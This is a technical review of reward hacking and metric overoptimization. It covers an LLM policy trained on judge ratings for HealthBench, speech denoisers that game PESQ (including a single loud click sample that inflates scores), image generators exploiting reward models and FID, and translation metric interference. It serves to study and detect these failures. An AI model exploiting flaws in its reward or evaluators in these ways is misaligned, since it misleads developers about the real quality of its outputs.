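A policy trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 30.7 on HealthBench, between Gemini alone (29.6) and DeepSeek alone (33.8). Dropping the 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 34.7. Training with a different pair of judges, and giving more weight to the more confident one, raised it to 36.4, compared with 33.9 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

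The choice of threshold raises doubts about how stable these gains are. These are the scores of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| 2% | 27.3 |
| 5% | 33.0 |
| 9% | 30.1 |
| 14% | 25.1 |

Dropping 2% of the answers should barely change the score, yet it fell by 4.1 points. The best threshold raised it by only 1.6 points. Chance differences between training runs may well explain much of this pattern, and the reported confidence intervals account only for the choice of test questions.

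The same experiments show how a held-out score can raise a false alarm. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge wrote such long answers that 97% of them hit a limit of about 1,000 tokens. Under that limit it scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 32.2 on the full benchmark, above the untrained model's 25.7. Some of the steep decline that Yang and colleagues saw in science may have a similar cause, since every science answer late in training reached the length limit.

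Filtering also discards the cases where disagreement is most informative. If one judge flags dangerous medical advice and the other misses it, the method drops the answer and the policy is never penalized for it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend separate audits of models trained this way. A developer could at least save the dropped answers and have a person read some of them.

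## Experiments with speech and image generators trained on one metric

Language-model judges all work in much the same way, by reading an answer and grading it. Measures of a speech recording can work on entirely different principles, so they are more likely to make separate errors. Researchers can also mix a clean recording with noise, have a model remove the noise and compare the result with the clean original.

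### PESQ and SI-SDR

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) became an international telecommunications standard in 2001. It matches the clean and processed recordings in level and timing, then converts both into a time-frequency representation modelled on human hearing. It adds up the differences between them and converts the total into a predicted rating. A newer standard, POLQA, has replaced it, but researchers who remove noise from speech still mostly use PESQ.

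The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR, compares the waveforms directly. *SDR* (2018) proposed it as a simpler and faster version of an older ratio. If s is the clean waveform and ŝ is the processed one, then

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖²),

where α is the scaling factor that brings the clean waveform as close as possible to the processed one. The numerator is the energy of the speech and the denominator is the energy of everything else, so 10 decibels means ten times as much speech as error. For waveforms that average zero, the ratio depends only on their correlation ρ and equals 10 log₁₀(ρ²/(1 − ρ²)).

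Turning up the volume therefore doesn't change the SI-SDR score, but almost any other alteration lowers it. As a result, according to *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning* (2024), SI-SDR penalizes changes that don't make speech harder to understand, and a single brief distortion can dominate the score of a whole recording.

### A model trained only on PESQ

To see how far PESQ could be pushed, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same neural network in different ways to remove noise. One version minimized the squared error of the waveform. Another, the PESQetarian, maximized a slightly simplified copy of PESQ and nothing else. These are the average scores on 824 test recordings:

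| | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | DNSMOS | ESTOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 8.4 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 18.8 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | −19.8 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without needing a clean recording for comparison, ESTOI estimates how intelligible the speech is, and the word error rate comes from a speech recognizer.

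The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but its SI-SDR was −19.8 dB. At that level, the error has about 95 times the energy of the speech, and the output's correlation with the clean waveform is only 0.10. Ten audio experts rated the results from 0 to 100 and scored the PESQetarian's output, which had added high-pitched artifacts, below the unprocessed noisy recordings.

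SI-SDR, POLQA and DNSMOS all fell below their values for the noisy input, so any one of them would have exposed the problem. POLQA's drop is the most surprising, because it takes a similar approach to PESQ, though it could score only a little over half of the recordings, mainly because many were too short. The exploit seems to have been so specific to PESQ that it didn't work even on a similar metric. ESTOI and the word error rate barely changed, because they measure whether speech is intelligible, and it still was.

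This is the clearest case in which disagreement between metrics coincided with real harm. It doesn't show whether the disagreement came early, because the researchers compared finished models and chose the checkpoint with the highest PESQ score.

### The click

A third version of the network was trained to maximize PESQ while minimizing SI-SDR, so that it would search for recordings that PESQ overrated. It learned to start each recording with a click so loud that nobody could hear the speech after it.

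De Oliveira and colleagues then left out the network and replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with 666. Samples of digital audio normally lie between −1 and 1. The change raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have been fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The trick works because PESQ matches the levels of the two recordings. It estimates each level from the recording's power, which is based on the sum of the squared samples. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to 120, but the click, with a value of 666, adds about 444,000, which is more than 99.9% of the total. The level estimate then depends almost entirely on the click, so PESQ severely underestimates the disturbance.

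PESQ doesn't penalize the click itself, even though it is a huge error. PESQ cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and fades each one in from zero, so it multiplies the first sample, where the click is, by zero. The click therefore distorts the level estimate but is removed before PESQ measures differences.

SI-SDR has no such step, so the click alone would lower it to about −36 dB in the example. SI-SDR scores many recordings unfairly because it is so sensitive to brief distortions, but the same sensitivity exposes this exploit.

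The researchers made the simplified copy of PESQ practically immune to clicks by estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the real PESQ. But this repair closes only that one loophole, and the PESQetarian had used a different one.

### Six recordings optimized directly

The split between PESQ and SI-SDR can occur without a neural network. De Oliveira and colleagues took six noisy recordings and used an optimizer to adjust the audio samples directly, over 25,000 steps, to raise the simplified PESQ score. The optimizer could not change the first and last few hundred samples, which ruled out the click.

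| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified PESQ (the training measure) | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| DNSMOS | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| ESTOI | 0.80 | 0.73 |

PESQ rose while SI-SDR fell on all six recordings. This time ESTOI fell as well. The researchers listened informally and heard distortions, and noise that was louder than in the original.

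The optimizer could reach a high PESQ score without reproducing the clean recording because PESQ doesn't penalize every departure from the original. The unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and realism that Blau and Michaeli proved does not explain this. The optimizer compared its output with the clean recording at every step, and reproducing that recording would have given the best possible score on both PESQ and SI-SDR.

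The first two rows of the table also show that the real and simplified PESQ scores started within 0.02 of each other and ended 0.64 apart. On some recordings, the real score eventually fell while the simplified one kept rising. Training had exploited a difference in implementation that hardly matters on ordinary audio.

### Three doses of PESQ

Developers usually train a model on PESQ combined with other loss terms, as de Oliveira and colleagues did in their 2026 comparison of three PESQ weights. The training loss of their main model, described in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement* (2024), adds two kinds of distance from the clean speech and subtracts PESQ multiplied by a weight of 0 (no PESQ), 0.0005 (a medium dose) or 0.001 (a high dose).

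The researchers tested each version on new recordings from the collection used in training (matched) and on a harder collection (mismatched). DistillMOS and SCOREQ are neural networks that predict listeners' ratings.

| | Matched: none | Medium | High | Mismatched: none | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 19.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
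| DistillMOS | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| SCOREQ | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.27 | 3.12 | 3.17 | 2.82 |

Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of recordings and chose the one that sounded better. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gave strengths of 0.534 for no PESQ, 0.371 for the medium dose and 0.095 for the high dose. These imply that a listener would prefer no PESQ to the medium dose 59% of the time, and the medium dose to the high dose 80% of the time. No PESQ and the medium dose were close on the matched recordings, but no PESQ was clearly ahead on the mismatched ones.

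The high dose did serious harm, while the medium dose did little or none on familiar material. On the matched recordings alone, POLQA and SCOREQ look like ideal alarms, because both rose slightly at the medium dose and fell below their starting values only at the high dose. SI-SDR had already dropped by more than 6 dB at the medium dose, and DistillMOS had also slipped, so an alarm based on either would have been premature.

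On the mismatched recordings, listeners instead preferred the version without PESQ at the medium dose. POLQA and SCOREQ still rose, but SI-SDR and DistillMOS fell, correctly indicating the harm. A developer who had chosen POLQA as the most reliable alarm after the first test would have missed this harm.

The size of the fall in SI-SDR also doesn't show how far the listeners' strengths fell. On the matched recordings, SI-SDR fell by 6.2 dB from no PESQ to the medium dose and by 5.5 dB from the medium to the high dose. But the listeners' strengths fell almost four times as much in the second step as in the first, measured on a logarithmic scale.

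The amount of SI-SDR lost per point of PESQ gained did change sharply. On the matched recordings, it rose from about 10 dB for the first increase in dose to about 32 dB for the second. On the mismatched recordings, it rose from about 12 dB to about 78 dB. A developer who raised the dose gradually could watch for this change, which resembles the changing slope between two measures in the theoretical models. The sign is promising but tentative, because it comes from three doses of one model, and the PESQ gains from the second increase are so small that the ratios are rough. Each dose was also a separately trained model, so the experiment can't show how many training steps of warning the sign would give.

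The study also tested a second noise-removal model, SEMamba, trained with and without a neural network that imitates PESQ. On the matched recordings, the network made little difference to any measure. On the mismatched ones, the version trained with it scored lower on PESQ itself, 2.16 against 2.21, and its SI-SDR was 2 dB lower. Overall, listeners preferred the version trained without it. In this case, PESQ scores on unfamiliar recordings were enough to reveal the problem without a second measure.

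### Composite scores that contain PESQ

Researchers often report three further scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which predict how listeners would rate the speech, the background and the overall result. Each is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounted for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL.

At the high dose, which listeners liked least by a wide margin, COVL rose from 3.53 to 4.33 on the matched recordings. COVL depends mostly on PESQ, so this rise provides little independent confirmation of the PESQ score.

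A popular set of six measures consists of PESQ, the three composites, a segment-by-segment signal-to-noise ratio and an intelligibility score (the study used ESTOI, the successor to the usual one). From training without PESQ to training with the high dose, PESQ and the composites rose, while the signal-to-noise ratio and ESTOI fell. A developer who followed the majority would have chosen the worst model, because four of the six measures depended largely on PESQ, the training measure. However, one composite, CBAK, peaked at the medium dose, probably because the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for 30% of its variance.

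The overlap between these metrics is visible in their formulas, so anyone can check for it before training starts. Other sets of metrics can share errors for reasons that are hard to trace.

### Speech scores without a clean recording

Real-world recordings have no clean original, so developers can't compute PESQ or SI-SDR for them. They instead use networks such as DNSMOS, which predict ratings from the processed recording alone, and many now train on those predictions too.

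Training on DNSMOS alone gave results similar to those with PESQ. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026), people preferred a model trained only on DNSMOS to its starting version in 37% of comparisons. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) reports that DNSMOS rose implausibly when it was the only reward, and fell when the reward was the similarity of the speaker's voice or of the spoken content.

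In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) show that held-out predictors can disagree. They trained a small noise-removal model on one predictor, whose score rose by 0.26. PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 dB, but the other predictors moved in different directions. DNSMOS fell by 0.08, while UTMOS rose by 0.02 and NISQA by 0.34. Someone who held out only NISQA would have seen strong evidence that quality had improved.

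A separate test in the same study suggests why. Alavi and Williamson trained small "attackers" to alter speech slightly so that a predictor's score rose while some independent measure got worse. They succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA but only 6% against UTMOS. A score as easy to inflate as NISQA's is poor evidence of quality, even when nobody is inflating it on purpose.

They also trained the noise-removal model on a version of the first predictor that had learned from earlier attacks. PESQ then fell by only 0.03, but SI-SDR still dropped by 5.8 dB. Either the audio was damaged in a way PESQ didn't detect, or SI-SDR fell even though the audio sounded no worse. There is no way to know which without a listening test.

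In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took finished recordings from seven systems in a noise-removal competition and added a faint signal to each, adjusted step by step to raise the average of DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. With the stronger setting, one system's scores rose by 0.71, 1.99, 0.49 and 0.30 respectively. DistillMOS, which was not used in the optimization, changed by at most 0.03 for any system, and PESQ fell slightly.

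Eleven listeners heard no improvement. The differences were not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a change of more than 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, about half the difference between two of the original systems.

DistillMOS was therefore accurate, since its scores stayed flat and the recordings sounded no better or worse. The gap between its scores and those of the optimized predictors had widened by as much as two points, so an alarm based on the gap would have correctly detected the optimization pressure but wrongly warned of harm.

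The four optimized predictors differ in design and training data, so before the optimization their agreement would have been some evidence of speech quality. When Ochiai and colleagues optimized for DNSMOS alone, its score rose and the other three fell. When they optimized for all four, all the scores rose.

The most common remedy is to train on several measures at once, which often helps. In the study with the 37% result, listeners most liked the model trained on a composite reward of DNSMOS, UTMOS and word error rate. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) pairs PESQ with SI-SDR for the same reason. The drawback is that a measure added to the reward is no longer held out, so the developer needs another one to watch.

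*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) describes a competition on isolating one speaker's voice in which disagreement between predictors influenced the choice of official measure. Near the end, the organizers noticed entries with unusually high overall DNSMOS scores that didn't match what they heard. These entries had no corresponding advantage on P808, another version of DNSMOS. The organizers compared both scores with human ratings of the leading entries. On one of the two tracks, the correlation was 0.18 for the overall score and 0.47 for P808, and they made P808 the official measure. Like PESQ and POLQA, the two scores disagreed despite being closely related.

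### Image generators trained on different rewards

A text prompt has no single correct image, so image generation has no equivalent of a clean recording to compare outputs with. Nearly all the available measures are models trained to predict what people like or whether an image fits its prompt.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes four training setups for the image generator Janus-Pro, each with a different reward. The first used HPS, which predicts which images people prefer. The second used GDino, which uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present. The third used ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. The fourth combined HPS and GDino. The researchers tracked eight measures over training runs of about 3,000 steps.

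Each run improved the measures most like its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and a score for aesthetic appeal but lowered scores on the checks of objects and meaning. Training on GDino or ORM did the opposite. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. Three of the eight measures, including two meant to judge prompt match or overall quality, did not rise consistently in any run.

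The images changed in ways that fit these scores. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and training on either of the other two single rewards produced plain scenes with one object in the middle. But all four runs also produced bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, and one image showed a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward had prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one with such an artifact. They checked which image each reward scored higher, counting a tie as half right.

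| Reward | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |

Guessing would be right half the time, give or take about 3.5 points for a sample of this size. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse, so they tended to give the images with artifacts higher scores. GDino and ORM mostly gave both images the same score. When the scores differed, they were right about three times in four, so these two metrics missed most artifacts but did not favor them.

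The measures disagreed a lot in these runs, enough to warn a developer who was watching. But the disagreement was about colour, style and missing objects. Balancing the rewards, as the combined run did, would have brought the measures into closer agreement while still leaving artifacts in the images.

Whether the images got worse overall is less clear. A separate benchmark had GPT-4o rate their realism from 0 to 1:

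| Generator | Before training | HPS | GDino | ORM | HPS and GDino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Every run improved the smaller generator on this score, but two of the four runs made the larger one less realistic. The eight measures had followed similar trends for both sizes. If GPT-4o is right, a similar pattern of disagreement among the measures accompanied both increases and decreases in realism.

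It is also possible that training didn't add the artifacts. Hong and colleagues built a detector for them, and its score did not improve meaningfully in any of the runs. This shows that the rewards failed to remove the artifacts, but not that the rewards caused them.

### A collapse near step 160

The harm is easier to see in an experiment from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a version of HPS. The reward rose throughout, but around step 160 the images collapsed into oversaturated colour. When they trained on UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. The researchers judged both changes by eye.

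They blame part of the problem on the training method, which generates several images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501. If a reward model gives similar images nearly equal scores, the division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into strong training signals. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward, and it failed sooner.

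The held-out measures gave a mixed picture:

| Reward used in training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.6 | 67.3 |

PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score were supposed to be independent checks on image quality, but all three rose when the generator was trained on HPSv2. Scores on the two benchmarks that test whether an image follows its prompt fell, which was a sign of a different fault from the oversaturated colours. With UnifiedReward as the training reward, all five scores rose, and nothing in the table indicates the dark style. The table has only one set of scores per reward, so it can't show whether the benchmark scores began to fall before step 160.

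How the first three measures work helps explain why they agree. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP (a widely used model that relates images to text) adjusted to predict human preferences. Aesthetic Score also works from CLIP's description of an image. ImageReward has a different base but was trained on the same kind of human choices. Like reward models with the same pretraining, they are likely to share errors.

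Benchmarks for prompt following can also disagree. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on the newer HPSv3. On short prompts, its score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++ but rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF. The researchers report that image quality visibly declined while the reward rose. In one example, the prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The trained generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

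Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the drift towards dark images by changing the training method, without adding a measure or changing the reward model. They replaced each image's UnifiedReward score with the share of the other images in its group that it beat. A set of measures that fails to reveal problems under one training method may therefore be good enough under another.

### Why speech exploits are easier to expose

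The speech exploits showed up because SI-SDR compares every sample with a known correct answer. Any click or high-pitched artifact that departs far enough from the original lowers the score, even though the metric has no built-in description of either. Changes that listeners don't mind lower it just as readily, which causes false alarms.

No such measure exists for an image made from a text prompt. The nearest substitute is FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Each of the other measures scores particular features, such as attractive colours or the presence of a requested object. Using more of them covers more features, but duplicated limbs do not lower an image's scores if none of the measures detects them.

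The difference comes more from having a reference than from whether the output is sound or pictures. Without a clean recording for comparison, speech quality predictors also disagree in misleading ways, as NISQA did. POLQA also shows that a held-out metric can expose an exploit even if it is fairly similar to the training metric, as long as it doesn't share the exploited weakness, which is hard to know in advance. SI-SDR is a safer choice because it is unlikely to share a weakness with a perceptual score.

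People had to notice the artifacts in images first. Hong and colleagues labelled about 200 images as normal or flawed and used them to refine the instructions for a general vision-language model, which then picked the normal image 80% of the time. Adding this artifact detector to the HPS reward raised the larger generator's realism score from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less vivid.

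## Observation of finished systems: image metrics, translation metrics and school tests

Most image generators and translation systems come without a record of how hard their developers optimized for any particular metric, so researchers can only compare the finished systems. These comparisons lack experimental controls, but they cover many more systems than experiments do and often include far more human ratings.

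### FID and human judgement

The dominant measure for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. Just before its final decision, the network describes each image by 2,048 numbers, or features. FID compares the mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ of the real images' features with the mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂ of the generated images' features:

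FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower is better. FID describes a whole set, usually 50,000 images, so it can't show which images are bad.

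*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 metrics with human judgement for 41 models trained on four image collections. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. They saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated, and a model scored well if they were often wrong.

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, produced the images people most often mistook for real on three of the four collections. On the fourth, a set of faces, they tied with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Yet GANs often had better FID scores. Except on a collection of very small pictures, no common metric based on Inception's features correlated strongly with people's judgements.

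FID also rewards variety, so a generator that makes realistic but repetitive images should score worse. Stein and colleagues found that variety didn't explain the discrepancy. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety of the training images less closely than most diffusion models did, but had a better FID. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, mostly removed the conflict with human judgement.

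Researchers had been choosing GAN designs by their FID for years before diffusion models became popular, which may have favoured designs that happen to suit Inception. But a single comparison of finished models can't separate the effect of that selection from a bias FID had from the start. The bias doesn't always favour GANs, either. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) reports that a diffusion model had a better FID than the GAN StyleSwin on one set of celebrity faces, although StyleSwin's images were better.

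### Lowering FID without better images

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed how much FID can improve while the images stay the same. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception's features for a portrait depend largely on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. A generator can therefore lower its FID by matching how often such objects appear in the real portraits.

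They generated 250,000 faces with the GAN StyleGAN2 and calculated how often to pick each one so that FID would be as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images according to those weights and measured the same distance with features from other networks:

| Network that supplies the features | Random images | Selected images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (standard FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
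| ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet's categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV, trained without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

Such a drop in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough, but the selected images looked no better. Checking the result with ResNet-50 would have shown an apparent improvement of more than a third because, like Inception, it depends on ImageNet's categories. Checking with CLIP would have given a much better warning that the images had not improved.

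The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, another face generator, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted faces. The CLIP-based distance was clearly better for StyleGAN2, in line with human judgement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the FIDs were similar because a network used to train Projected FastGAN had learned from ImageNet and leaked information about ImageNet's categories. They still consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and are mainly concerned about comparisons between very different architectures or training methods.

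Repeating a comparison with a second set of features can also ease suspicion about a system. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) repeated its FID comparison with SwAV's features, and the improvement held. This is only moderately reassuring, because Stein and colleagues found that SwAV's features depend on much the same parts of an image as those of networks trained on categories.

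### Image metrics in 2026

FID remains standard. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) reports it alongside measures of fidelity and diversity and the Inception Score, which is computed with the same network as FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds a distance based on DINOv2. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), other alternatives drop FID's assumption that the features are normally distributed.

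Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, point out that several generators now have a better FID than real photographs. ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68 against its training photographs, while recent generators score 1.5 or less. But when 17 people compared sets of images, they preferred the real photographs to images from even the best generator tested. Yang and colleagues propose a broader score, FDr⁶. For each of six networks, it divides the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance, then averages the six ratios, so the validation photographs themselves score 1.

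They also trained generators directly on such distances. These are the results for one small generator, with the CLIP ratio as a held-out measure:

| Features used in training | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

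Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID, although the researchers saw better-formed objects in the images. A developer using FID as a held-out metric would have had a false alarm. Training on Inception lowered FID far below the level of real photographs but improved the CLIP ratio by only a tenth, so the images improved, though by much less than the change in FID suggested.

In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimized the Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher. FID was still better than at the start, at 2.09, but FDr⁶ rose to 50.66 and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, so the disagreement accompanied real harm. The evidence from another generator family, JiT, is harder to interpret. Training on Inception improved FID and worsened FDr⁶ at all three sizes, but it also cut generation from 50 steps to one, which could account for some of the damage.

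FID can also conflict with other measures when nobody has optimized anything. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) varied only the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the ImageReward score. They also improved FID when the images were compared with collections of faces, but worsened it with three collections of varied photographs. Results with DINOv2 features also depended on the collection. Lee and Pak had no human ratings, but their results show fairly clearly that a developer who changes the reference collection can change whether FID agrees with ImageReward.

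Sometimes the training measure improves but FID doesn't. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined several diffusion models at each step of generation, which slightly lowered the training loss without consistently improving FID. This result is disappointing given the extra computing, but it isn't overoptimization.

### Fidelity and diversity

Some pairs of measures are supposed to disagree. A generator that produced the same perfect picture of a cat every time would have high fidelity and almost no diversity. FID combines the two into one number, so researchers often also report precision, which measures fidelity, and recall, which measures diversity.

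*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains how precision and recall are calculated for generated images. Each real image is the centre of a sphere in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. For recall, the spheres are centred on the generated images instead, and the score is the share of real images inside them.

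Precision and recall can both be correct when one rises and the other falls. Stein and colleagues compared two settings of the diffusion model DiT. With strong guidance, which pushes each image towards its category, DiT produced images that people more often mistook for real ones but that were less varied. Which setting is better depends on the use, as with the trade-off between accuracy and realism.

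In Yang and colleagues' comparison, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, while images from the generator MAR-H had 0.80 and 0.62. MAR-H's higher precision suggests that it stayed close to typical images instead of covering the unusual ones.

Outliers can inflate both measures and distort this reading. An unusual real photograph has a very large sphere, so many generated images can fall inside it and raise precision. Scattered, unrealistic outputs also have large spheres, which raise recall. Naeem and colleagues therefore propose two replacements, density and coverage, which use spheres only around real images. Density is the average number of spheres that contain each generated image, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image.

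Coverage has a known expected value for a perfect generator. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal, large numbers, a sphere contains no generated images only when the k images nearest its centre are all real. The probability of this is 1/2ᵏ, so expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or about 0.97 for k = 5. Precision and recall have no such simple formula, so it is harder to say how much of a shortfall is normal.

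Precision and recall are also less reliable measures than their names suggest. Stein and colleagues found that models with high precision didn't consistently produce images that people mistook for real, and that recall captured more than diversity.

### Translations chosen by the metric that grades them

Translation systems often use a quality metric to choose their output. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system generates candidate translations, scores each one as if the others were correct translations, and returns the one with the highest average score. In quality-estimation re-ranking, the system returns the candidate that scores highest on a metric that needs no reference translation. Both methods resemble best-of-n, and evaluators may later use the same metric to grade the system.

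Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to generate 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. A lower score is better for MetricX but worse for the other three metrics.

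| How the system chose | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no selection | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| By chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. A lead of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule overstates the benefit when COMET has chosen the outputs. MetricX also improved and BLEURT fell slightly, but in the other three language directions all the neural metrics rose. These metrics were trained on similar human ratings, so a developer who checked COMET's choices with another neural metric would usually have seen that score rise too.

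The fall in chrF shows that selection has put pressure on COMET, but it probably doesn't show that the translations got worse. Earlier human evaluations consistently found that translations chosen with quality metrics were better than ordinary output. chrF penalizes translations that use different words from the reference, even though people may like them.

The effect was also uneven across texts, which the averages don't show. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for about 63% of the texts, and the conflict came from roughly a third. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

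Language-model judges behaved like the other neural metrics. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose among translations from Chinese into English, the average score it assigned rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Interference was milder when a metric chose the training data instead of the final output. Pombal and colleagues trained small models, each on 80,000 examples that one metric had picked from 10 million. Nearly all the metrics scored these models above one trained on random examples, so the improvement was probably real. But each metric tended to give its best score to the model whose data it or a closely related metric had picked, which made it hard to tell which metric picked the best data.

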